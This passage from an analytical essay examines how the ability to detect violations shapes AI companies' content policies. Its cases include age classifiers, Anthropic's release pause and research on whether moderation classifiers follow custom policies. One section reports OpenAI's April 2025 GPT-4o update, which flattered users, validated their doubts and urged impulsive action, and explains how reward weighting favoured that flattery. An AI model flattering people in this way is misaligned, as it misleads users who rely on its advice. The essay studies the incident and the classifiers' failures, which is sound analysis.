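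So OpenAI was willing to use the classifier to protect teenagers before it was willing to use it to admit adults, probably because the same mistake has different consequences in the two cases. The last column of this table assumes that adult mode would have relied on prediction alone.

| User | Classifier's estimate | Result under the January protections | Result with adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|
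| Minor | Minor | Extra protections | No erotica |
| Minor | Adult | Ordinary ChatGPT, as before | Erotica |
| Adult | Minor | Extra protections until a selfie check | No erotica until a selfie check |
| Adult | Adult | Ordinary ChatGPT, as before | Erotica |

If the classifier missed a teenager in January, that teenager kept the version of ChatGPT they already had. With adult mode, the same error would have given them access to erotica. A company can therefore add a restriction with a weaker classifier than it would need to lift one.

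### How many teenagers the classifier would miss

The Wall Street Journal reported that at one stage of testing the classifier mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The newspaper also cited internal estimates that roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. At that error rate, up to 12 million of them could have reached erotic chats.

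This calculation assumes that an error rate from one stage of testing would apply to every teenager who used the product. It also relies on an estimate of how many teenagers use it, because OpenAI doesn't know its users' ages. Finally, it assumes that any teenager wrongly labeled an adult would get access, and reports differ on that. Business Today (2026) expected that users would have to verify they were over 18, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes a plan based on prediction instead of hard identity checks. If everyone had to show a selfie or an identity document, far fewer than 12 million teenagers would get through.

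The true number could also be higher than the test rate implies. The teenagers in OpenAI's tests may have had no reason to try to look like adults, but some would have had a reason once erotica was available. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's advisers warned that minors would find ways around the protections.

The Financial Times put the classifier's error rate at about 10%, which The Next Web took to mean that OpenAI might misclassify one in ten users. An error rate for all users is a poor guide to how many minors a classifier misses. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. If 100 million of them were minors, a program that labeled everybody an adult would misclassify only 12.5% of users but miss every minor.

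OpenAI could identify more teenagers by lowering the classifier's threshold, but it would also misclassify more adults. If it misclassified 2% of the other 700 million users as teenagers, 14 million adults would have to prove their age. Tom's Guide reported in March that some adults were complaining that ChatGPT had identified them as teenagers.

OpenAI told the Journal that its classifier performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

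### Other reasons for the delay

People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that competing priorities, caution inside the company and unsolved technical problems contributed to the March delay. Some of these reasons had nothing to do with age. In January, OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts, unanimously opposed adult mode. Besides worrying about minors, its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A perfect age classifier would not have resolved that objection, since adults can become dependent too. But OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead, so the advice alone did not stop the project.

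The Next Web reports that some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". By March, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

A second detection problem was telling legal erotica from illegal erotica in the text itself. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios, which proved difficult to filter out. A company that refuses all erotica doesn't have to make this distinction. Similarly, the service in Ofcom's example bans all nudity because it might miss the harmful kinds.

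The evidence that a classifier delayed the permission is therefore good for the December delay and weaker for each later one. With a perfect age classifier, OpenAI might well have launched adult mode in early 2026, but by late March it probably would not have, because it had decided to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. Simo's statement also cannot rule out that OpenAI found it more comfortable to blame an unfinished classifier than to admit doubts about the product.

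### Separate rules for teenagers

Once OpenAI could sort accounts by predicted age, it could also write stricter rules for teenagers without imposing them on adults. On August 18, 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically enrolls anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the classifier estimates to be under 18. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, added that it shouldn't call itself a friend.

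Before the classifier's January rollout, OpenAI had already published principles for users under 18 and gave extra protections to teenagers who stated their real age at sign-up. But anyone can lie about their age, and a detailed rule for teenagers is more worthwhile if a classifier can also apply it to those who lied. The order of events fits this explanation for the August rules, though nobody at OpenAI appears to have given it.

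The technology writer Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version amounts to an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. If Elgan is right, adults have looser rules because of money, and the classifier only made it practical to treat teens and adults differently.

Sorting accounts by age does not help OpenAI detect breaches of the new rules. Deciding whether a reply encourages emotional dependence takes judgment, whatever the user's age. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that some protections worked but others failed. A tester posing as a 13-year-old chatted about self-harm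 for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent's, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent. Longer tests on other accounts, some lasting an hour, also produced no alert. Better age prediction would not have fixed this, because ChatGPT did not recognize the danger in the conversation.

OpenAI set another age-based limit on October 30. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looks harmless and nothing suggests violent intent. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".

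Neither limit requires a classifier to work out why somebody wants the information. A 16-year-old writing a story about a burglary and a 16-year-old planning one might ask the same question about an alarm. If OpenAI could reliably tell them apart, it could refuse only the one planning a burglary. It uses predicted age instead, which exempts most adults but not the young writer. The limit on past attacks applies to adults too, so a historian gets the same reduced answer as a would-be attacker. Weak detection of intent may have made both rules stricter, and OpenAI describes "recognizing risk" as one of the unsolved problems in preventing violence. But it may also have limited answers about past attacks because it decided that nobody needs a chatbot to reconstruct them.

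OpenAI said at the same time that it had strengthened its age prediction, which now keeps checking new signals and can later move a user into the teen version. Accurate prediction matters more as the gap between the two sets of rules grows. An adult locksmith whom the classifier takes for a teenager now loses access to practical answers about security systems as well as to sexual role play, at least until Persona confirms the locksmith's age.

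### Anthropic's release pause

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and the pause delayed some launches. The essay also argues that the safeguards developers choose, and how they test them, determine whether people can misuse an AI system to launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

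Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). The delay was a separate decision and is not evidence about misuse classifiers. It did not affect the models Anthropic already offered (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

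Amodei's phrase about "more capable models" suggests how a classifier can become inadequate without getting any worse. The expected harm from misuse is roughly:

attempts × share of attempts the classifier misses × harm from each success

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a new model's help is ten times as damaging as the old model's. The expected harm stays the same only if the classifier's miss rate falls to 0.5%. A company whose models improve quickly therefore needs better classifiers just to keep releasing them under the same rules.

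Amodei's statement nearly answers the counterfactual question, since it makes release conditional on better classifiers. He made it while arguing for regulation, and he describes Anthropic's strategy as showing other companies by example that responsible practices are possible. That gives the company a reason to publicize the pause. But holding back finished products is expensive, which makes the stated reason more believable. The pause is much weaker evidence about the wording of Anthropic's usage rules, because it determines whether the public gets a model, not what the rules forbid.

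Waiting also creates different incentives than narrowing a rule. When the invented bank redefined harmful advice, it lost much of its reason to buy a better classifier. Anthropic has a strong reason to build one, because it cannot sell its new models widely until it does. Amodei favors pauses in training for similar reasons. He proposes that the government block training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law could require Anthropic's competitors to wait, as Anthropic does voluntarily.

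Both companies were more open about adapting than a bank that changes its policy without telling anyone. Altman and Simo told the public that adult mode depended on sorting users by age, and Amodei named the misuse classifiers. But the 12% figure came from a newspaper, and Amodei's account of the pause gives neither an error rate nor the rate Anthropic would accept. Customers therefore cannot judge how close the classifiers are to being good enough.

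## What goes unwritten, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic announced what they were waiting for, but a company that never writes a rule has nothing to announce, so outsiders have to infer why. If companies' ability to detect violations determines which rules they write, the missing rules should mostly concern harms that ordinary checks cannot find.

### Harms that one message does not show

A typical guardrail checks one message, or one prompt and its reply. The hypothetical bank's chatbot could harm customers in several ways that this check would miss.

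| Harm | Invented example | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that builds up | A lonely customer chats with the bot every night for months and stops calling his friends. Every reply is kind. | Months of conversations, and some knowledge of his life |
| Unequal treatment | The bot mentions a hardship program to 30% of customers who write fluent English and 24% of those who don't. | Results for both groups |
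| Missing information | The bot describes a loan accurately but leaves out a cheaper one the customer could get. | The bank's list of loans and the customer's records |
| Facts outside the conversation | The bot explains to a man how to add himself to his mother's account. She has not agreed to it. | The mother's wishes |

Even a few hundred replies might not reveal the unequal treatment. With 100 customers in each group, the standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance) is about 6 percentage points, as large as the observed gap. With 10,000 in each group, it falls to about 0.6 points, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the gap.

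Testers can find unequal treatment more easily than a live filter can. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public guide to how its models should behave, gives the example of a model that scores a proof 5 out of 5 when the student is named Mike and 4.5 when she is named Maria. Either score might look reasonable on its own. A tester can submit the same proof under both names, but a live filter has only real students' work to compare, and students rarely hand in identical proofs.

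A company can also give the checker more information. OpenAI now uses safety summaries that carry context from one ChatGPT conversation to another. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These summaries could help with harm that builds up, but they would not help the bank's chatbot determine what the mother wants.

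### No rule, a vague rule or an unmeasured rule

Suppose the bank's chatbot persuades a customer who is behind on her payments to take out another loan, and the bank's dashboard records no violation. The dashboard would look the same under each of these policies:

| What the policy says | Did the reply break it? | What the bank lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about lending | No | A rule |
| "Treat customers responsibly" | Reviewers may disagree | A definition |
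| "Never suggest a new loan to a customer who has mentioned a missed payment" | Yes | A test |

Outsiders usually see only the harm, so they can easily think a rule is missing when the bank has written it but doesn't measure compliance. But only a missing or vague rule could be evidence that weak detection affected what the bank wrote.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI risks, worried that people would make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good (Fortune, 2025).

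OpenAI already had a rule against this. The Model Spec it had published two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On factual questions, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing. That rule is precise enough to test by asking the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and comparing the facts in the two answers. The rule for matters of opinion is looser, but it comes with examples. In one, a user shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a reply that praises it without mentioning the syllables breaks the rule.

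Nobody measured compliance before the release. OpenAI acknowledges that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and went ahead. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* stresses that OpenAI released the update despite its own written instruction.

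OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. The total reward is:

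main signal + w × user ratings

Here w is the weight OpenAI gives to the ratings. The candid reply scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the main signal and 0.5 lower on ratings. Training therefore favors flattery when w exceeds 0.6, although the written rule is the same for any w.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches based on testers' judgment, even when the metrics look good. That promise could matter more than the tests, because a few people had noticed the problem without any metric.

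The episode is good evidence against the claim that companies write only the rules they can measure. It also fits the multitask model, since there was a metric for pleasing users but none for candor.

### Emotional reliance

In the same account, OpenAI disclosed that it had been researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT but had not made that research part of its release process. The change came in stages during 2025:

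- On August 15, OpenAI launched a version of GPT-5 for which its test of emotional reliance was not yet available.
- On October 3, it released an updated model meant to respond better to people in distress.
- On October 27, it published results from the new test and announced that emotional reliance would join its standard safety tests for future models. The same day, it published a Model Spec containing a rule headed "Respect real-world ties".

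OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a language model grades the replies against OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. The August version passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%. The August version would pass more often in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases its models were handling badly.

The new rule forbids a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". Neither users nor companies that build on the model can override it. The rule concerns someone's life over time, so no classifier could apply it to a single reply. The Model Spec therefore adds examples of replies that break it, such as one claiming to understand the user as nobody else could. A grader can recognize these. A high test score means that the model produces fewer of them, but it doesn't measure whether fewer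 people are withdrawing from their friends.

Being able to test for a breach probably helped OpenAI sharpen a rule it already had in some form. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the revision as making "longstanding goals more explicit". The test also grades replies against existing policies, so OpenAI must have had some internal rule before it had a score. OpenAI says it first defines a harm, then measures it, and then has outside experts review the definitions and policies.

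OpenAI's approach to drafting gives another reason to expect a link. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually aims to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do, staying close to what they already do or what it has concrete plans to achieve. A company that works this way may postpone a rule until it knows how to make a model follow it, which is hard to learn without a test. This could explain why a rule appears late, but it is a weaker explanation for a rule that never appears. The sycophancy rule also shows that OpenAI doesn't always wait for a test.

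### Manipulation and discrimination

The October results cover 13 categories of disallowed content, including harassment, extremism and self-harm. None covers manipulation or unequal treatment, yet the Model Spec published the same day has rules on both. "Uphold fairness" forbids the assistant from showing preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. Another rule forbids it from steering users toward its own agenda through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. The rule on honesty also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes.

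OpenAI may have tested these rules elsewhere. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. Those tests came after the text, but one would expect them to come first if OpenAI wrote only rules it had already learned to measure.

It is still unclear whether the manipulation rule covers a bank that instructs its chatbot to sell loans, because the rule concerns the model's own agenda and this agenda is the bank's. OpenAI separately commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, but a pushy sales conversation may or may not count as that.

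OpenAI has written more rules in some cases because its assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions. It says that specific guidance makes the assistant's behavior more predictable when those facts are missing. The limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons seem to work similarly.

OpenAI is unusual, however, because it makes the model, and a document about the model's behavior has to cover almost everything people might do with it. The workplace policies compared earlier had no rule against manipulating customers, and a bank could easily assume that its supplier had dealt with that problem.

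### Other reasons for silence

A company might leave out a rule because writing it down would acknowledge a possible harm. If a bank forbids its chatbot to exploit anxious customers, a customer's lawyer could use the rule to show that the bank knew this might happen. One of the Model Spec's goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. But that goal can also be a reason to write a rule, since a company with no policy on a known danger may look careless.

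An organization may also have a rule but leave it out of the public text. OpenAI says that the Model Spec does not include every internal policy distinction. Some omissions have a good reason, because a detailed policy on dangerous information can itself contain that information.

Experts may disagree about what a rule should require. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three sources of disagreement: people misapply the policy, the policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. Better wording can help with ambiguity, but a company whose experts hold different values has to choose a side, and it may prefer to write nothing. Disagreement is hard to separate from weak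 detection as a reason for leaving a rule unwritten, because inconsistent labels also weaken a classifier.

Commercial interest is another possible reason, especially for gaps in the rules on dependence, since a user who relies on a chatbot keeps coming back. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the sycophancy episode that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" (Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025)). City AM's *ChatGPT* likewise describes a company that has to balance safety against engagement and pressure to make money. OpenAI has publicly committed not to optimize replies for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit users. Outsiders cannot easily check this, though the commitment gives them something to hold the company to. OpenAI still wrote rules against flattery and dependence, so commercial interest explains its decision to launch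 the April update better than it explains what the rules say.

Some rules go unwritten because nobody has thought of the harm. OpenAI says it saw less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year before the April update, and that such use had not been a primary focus. If so, the test and the rule on real-world ties may have come late partly because the company was slow to notice how people were using its product.

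These explanations predict different timing. If a rule was missing because the harm was hard to detect, it should appear after a better test is developed. If nobody had thought of the harm, the rule should appear after an incident, and if money was the obstacle, it should appear after public pressure. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties followed all three within a few months, so its date cannot show which one mattered most.

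### Finding the gaps

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes Policy Projector, a tool developed at Apple for finding missing rules before an incident exposes them. It starts with a collection of prompts and the model's replies. It places each pair as a dot on a map, with similar pairs close together, and marks the ones that existing policies cover. A cluster with no policy may be a gap. The designer can ask a language model to suggest a name and definition for the cluster, find other cases that match, and write an if-then rule for them.

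The researchers tried the map with 12 people who worked on AI safety at Apple. Each spent an hour designing a policy for an imaginary feature that summarizes emails and texts, using 400 deliberately difficult messages and a model's summaries of them. The experts first looked for gaps in a written list of harms they already knew from work. Four considered the list comprehensive and found none. With the map, all 12 found gaps beyond those they had already named.

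They wrote 24 policies and defined 31 new concepts, 28 of them distinct. Some policies loosened a restriction. One expert realized that a summary should not hide a threat from its target, and wrote a rule to show such messages with a warning instead of blocking them.

That rule is also a small example of a tool changing a policy's text. The expert wanted the rule to cover a threat combined with any one of three categories of violence. The version of Policy Projector in the study could join conditions only with "and", so the written rule required all three categories at once. It would not cover a threat to punch someone that had no graphic detail. The researchers later added "or" and "not" to the tool. The rule was written in an exercise and Apple did not adopt it, but both the expert's intention and the resulting text are on record, which is rare.

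Two other remarks support the view that detection limits what people write. One expert said that adding a new category at work meant relying on keyword matching or expensive data labeling. Another recalled times when "a policy couldn't be applied" to a behavior, and said the tool now made it possible to define a concept for it. Both experts worked at the same company, and the tool's makers ran the study. The experts used the map after they had spent time thinking about gaps, so some of the extra ideas may have come from the additional time.

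The tool also misses some categories. In a separate test, the researchers hid 8 of 18 known categories and checked whether the tool would suggest them. A single run recovered 40% of them on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. The tool repeatedly missed some categories, including adult content and conspiracy theories.

Like a guardrail, the map also misses problems that don't show up in a single exchange, because each dot is one prompt and one reply. A customer's growing dependence would be spread across hundreds of dots that each look harmless, and a loan the chatbot never mentioned would not appear at all.

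Incident reviews and complaints can reveal some of these harms. OpenAI lists public feedback and problems found in its own testing among the main reasons it updates the Model Spec. Its review of the April update also uncovered the testers' doubts, which its metrics had missed. But Lam and colleagues point out that a company relying on such reports deals with problems one at a time, after they happen.

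Complaints also depend on the victim noticing the harm. Maria doesn't see Mike's score, and the customer who took the expensive loan doesn't know about the cheap one. Someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot may give it a thumbs-up. A company has to look for these harms itself, by swapping names in test prompts, comparing replies with a list of facts they should contain, or asking customers months later how they are doing.

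### Why an absence is hard to explain

None of these methods shows why a rule is missing. An uncovered cluster on the map looks the same whether the designers never noticed it, argued about it for a year, or dropped it on a lawyer's advice. Comparing dated versions of a policy can show when the designers added a rule, but it doesn't help with rules they never added.

Internal records would sometimes help. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final text. If the company keeps rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them, a researcher could count how often "we can't test this" was among those reasons. The bank could keep a similar list with little effort, though its lawyers might object to recording harms it had decided not to forbid. Even a complete list would leave out rules that nobody proposed, including those that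 drafters held back because they assumed no one could enforce them.

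## Do custom classifiers apply the policy they are given?

Policy-reading classifiers remove the limit on written rules only if they apply the policy they receive. CoPE was trained on contradictory policies so that it would not rely on ideas it had learned earlier. A classifier that relies on such ideas might apply a conventional hate speech ban well but an unusual rule badly, and a conventional test would not reveal the problem.

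### The same case under different rules

Researchers test whether a classifier applies its policy by keeping the content fixed, changing the policy so that the correct answer changes, and checking whether the classifier's answer changes too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A classifier correctly flagged the case, but it also did so when given an unrelated rule or no rule at all. The paper calls this failure rule blindness.

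If only the rule changes, a classifier could ignore the case and learn that strict wording means a violation and permissive wording means none. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets that each combine two rules with two cases. This invented set is about how long the bank keeps its chat records.

| What the bank did | Rule A: delete within 90 days | Rule B: keep for at least 90 days |
|---|---|---|
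| Deleted a record after 30 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Deleted a record after 400 days | Violation | Allowed |

If the bank switches from Rule A to Rule B, both answers should reverse. A classifier that treats long storage as bad under any rule gives the same answer across each row, so it gets two of the four answers right (50% accuracy) but never a whole set. Random guessing would get all four right in one set out of 16, or about 6%.

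LPG, a classifier designed to read policies, got all four answers right in 1% of the sets. A general language model that had to answer in a single token got no sets fully right. When the same model could reason step by step first, it got 74% of sets fully right. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only about 40 sets, with one prompt.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) had already reported a similar weakness in other models. The researchers took content that broke a rule in a longer policy, deleted only that rule, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". It did in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when the model reasoned first, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies. All three setups flagged almost nothing when the researchers removed the entire policy, so the models were using it in some way, but often not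 the particular rule the content broke.

Li and colleagues think models tend to make little use of the policy and fall back on their earlier safety training. *SingGuard* describes a similar shortcut, in which a classifier connects surface patterns in the content directly to fixed labels. To make LPG rely on the policy, Li and colleagues trained it on varied lists of rules and required it to name the rule that the content had broken. In a later test by Sadhu and colleagues, LPG named the right rule 91–95% of the time. But when they replaced that rule with one permitting the same conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. So even if a bank's classifier cites the correct clause, the bank can't assume that the clause determined the decision.

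Some models also react to changes that should make no difference. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four language models as judges of 150 records of AI agents' behavior. The models responded strongly when a strict policy became lenient, but some also changed their answers when the researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another, so an organization has to test whether rewording its own policy changes the answers.

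### Images near a policy boundary

Image classifiers face the same problem. A policy for medical education might allow a picture of a naked body that a family-safe policy blocks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 2,000 questions about 265 images. Nearly all the images are acceptable under some of the test's policies and not under others. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the classifier should flag the image if any of them forbids it.

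The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of questions in which the same image requires opposite answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that never changed its answer would score 0%.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a safety classifier | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
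| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never got both sides of a pair right. F1 is misleading here because the correct answer is "violation" about half the time, so a program that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 67%.

PolicyShiftGuard shows that training can make a model much better at applying the policy it is given. Song and colleagues built it from a general model that scored only 4.8% on the paired measure. They trained it on pairs of questions about the same image, one with a policy that permits the image and one with a policy that blocks it, and rewarded it for rating the image as more unsafe under the blocking policy. Without that reward, its F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%.

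Nudity and violence were easier for many models than regulated goods, brands, private information or text inside an image. Nudity and violence are often visually obvious, while the rules for the other categories depend on smaller details and more precise exceptions.

People who took the test agreed with its labels 89% of the time. The labels came from a program that applied each policy to facts that three AI models had extracted from the images, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

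### Words, intent and instructions

Text rules differ in the kind of evidence they require. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, compared three rules:

- The appearance rule forbids severe or dominant offensive language.
- The intention rule forbids content whose author supports harm.
- The demonstration rule forbids usable instructions for causing harm.

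Asking how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule, because the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta, flagged the question under both rules.

The models were good at finding offensive words but flagged too many harmless uses, such as jokes and quotations. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of violations of the appearance rule but only 33% of violations of the intention rule. It was still 91% accurate on the intention rule because few comments broke it.

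Cases were hardest when the intention and demonstration rules required different answers. Across four datasets, GPT-5.2 got both answers right in 17% to 53% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7% to 47%. These figures depend on labels that Zhang and colleagues derived from another model's scores. When five people labeled a sample of 200 texts, their majority vote matched the derived labels 84% of the time on intention and 98% on demonstration, so label errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

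Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify, because the same sentence can be an insult from a stranger and a sign of affection within the group the word once targeted. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. Agreement between the models and the community labels was close to chance, and for the slur against Black people it was mostly below chance. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

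Two of the moderation systems could not accept a new definition. For the others, Chance and Chang added a definition of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. The explanations began to include words from the definition, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", sometimes when the model was calling a post derogatory.

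Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, with its F1 rising from 45% to 64% after the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory uses (by 0.06 on average) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13). Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, although the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the sentence had some of its intended effect. The models in this study are mostly from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

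### A whole platform's policy

The tests described so far use rules that researchers wrote or adapted to make models fail. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) instead used the policy of Bluesky, a social network. They labeled 4,000 real posts themselves and gave the models either written instructions or examples of Bluesky's past decisions. The table shows results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Every model except the one marked "with examples" received the written policy.

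| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5, with examples | 53% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 41% |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier built from Llama 4 | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% | 13% |

Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the policy, so finding one more violation raises recall by about four percentage points. The small difference between instructions and examples is therefore meaningless, but the difference between Gemini and Bluesky's own system is too large to dismiss.

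With Gemini and GPT-5.6, labeling the posts from examples also cost about three times as much as using written instructions, because each prompt with examples had to include many old posts and their images.

The models used the policy text. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of forbidden categories, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and F1 rose by up to 25%.

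Training for safety seems to have made the specialized classifiers worse at this task. Llama Guard had an F1 of only 14% with its own fixed categories. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to 24%, still far below that of the general model Meta built it from. Shieldstral was supposed to adapt to any policy, yet it flagged 34% of the random posts. Its developers trained it on short yes-or-no questions, so it may not be suited to a policy of about 3,000 words.

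Majumdar and colleagues did not test how the models would respond to a changed version of Bluesky's policy. Many of Bluesky's categories, such as pornography, threats and self-harm, also appear in ordinary safety training. Gemini's result is therefore good evidence that a general model can moderate under a fairly conventional policy, but weaker evidence that it could do so under an unusual one.

### What an unusual rule can expect

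NVIDIA's tests of its own classifier show how much results can vary between policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts custom policies. The model was tested on policies from four domains and on five scenarios in which organizations have different needs. The table compares its F1 scores with those of Granite Guardian 3.3, a competing classifier.

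| Policy | Nemotron | Nemotron with reasoning | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain: safety | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Domain: prompt injection | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| Domain: tax | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| Domain: finance | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Scenario: language learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scenario: film | 86% | 73% | 81% |
| Scenario: Arab book publisher | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Scenario: public prosecutor | 73% | 76% | 69% |
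| Scenario: games | 72% | 83% | 68% |

Without reasoning, Nemotron's scores differ by 28 points between scenarios, while the two classifiers' scores on the same policy never differ by more than 5 points. For these products, an organization's choice of rule matters much more than its choice of classifier.

An organization with an unusual rule can therefore learn very little from Nemotron's overall average of 85%. Its own result might be like the one for language learning or like the one for games. At 72%, if precision and recall were equal, the classifier would miss 28 of every 100 violations, and 28 of every 100 flags would be mistakes. The share of mistaken flags would be higher where violations are rarer than in the test. Even the finance score may overstate how well the classifier would do in other specialized fields, because the training data included custom policies on finance, health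 care and education.

Song and colleagues measured more directly how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar policies. The smaller version of PolicyShiftGuard was 87% accurate on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 61% accurate on policies kept out of its training. The larger version fell from 86% to 70%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, was 70% accurate on the first group and 78% accurate on the second. An organization whose rule resembles a classifier's training policies might reasonably choose the specialized model, but one with a new kind of rule should test a general model too.

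### When reasoning is worth its cost

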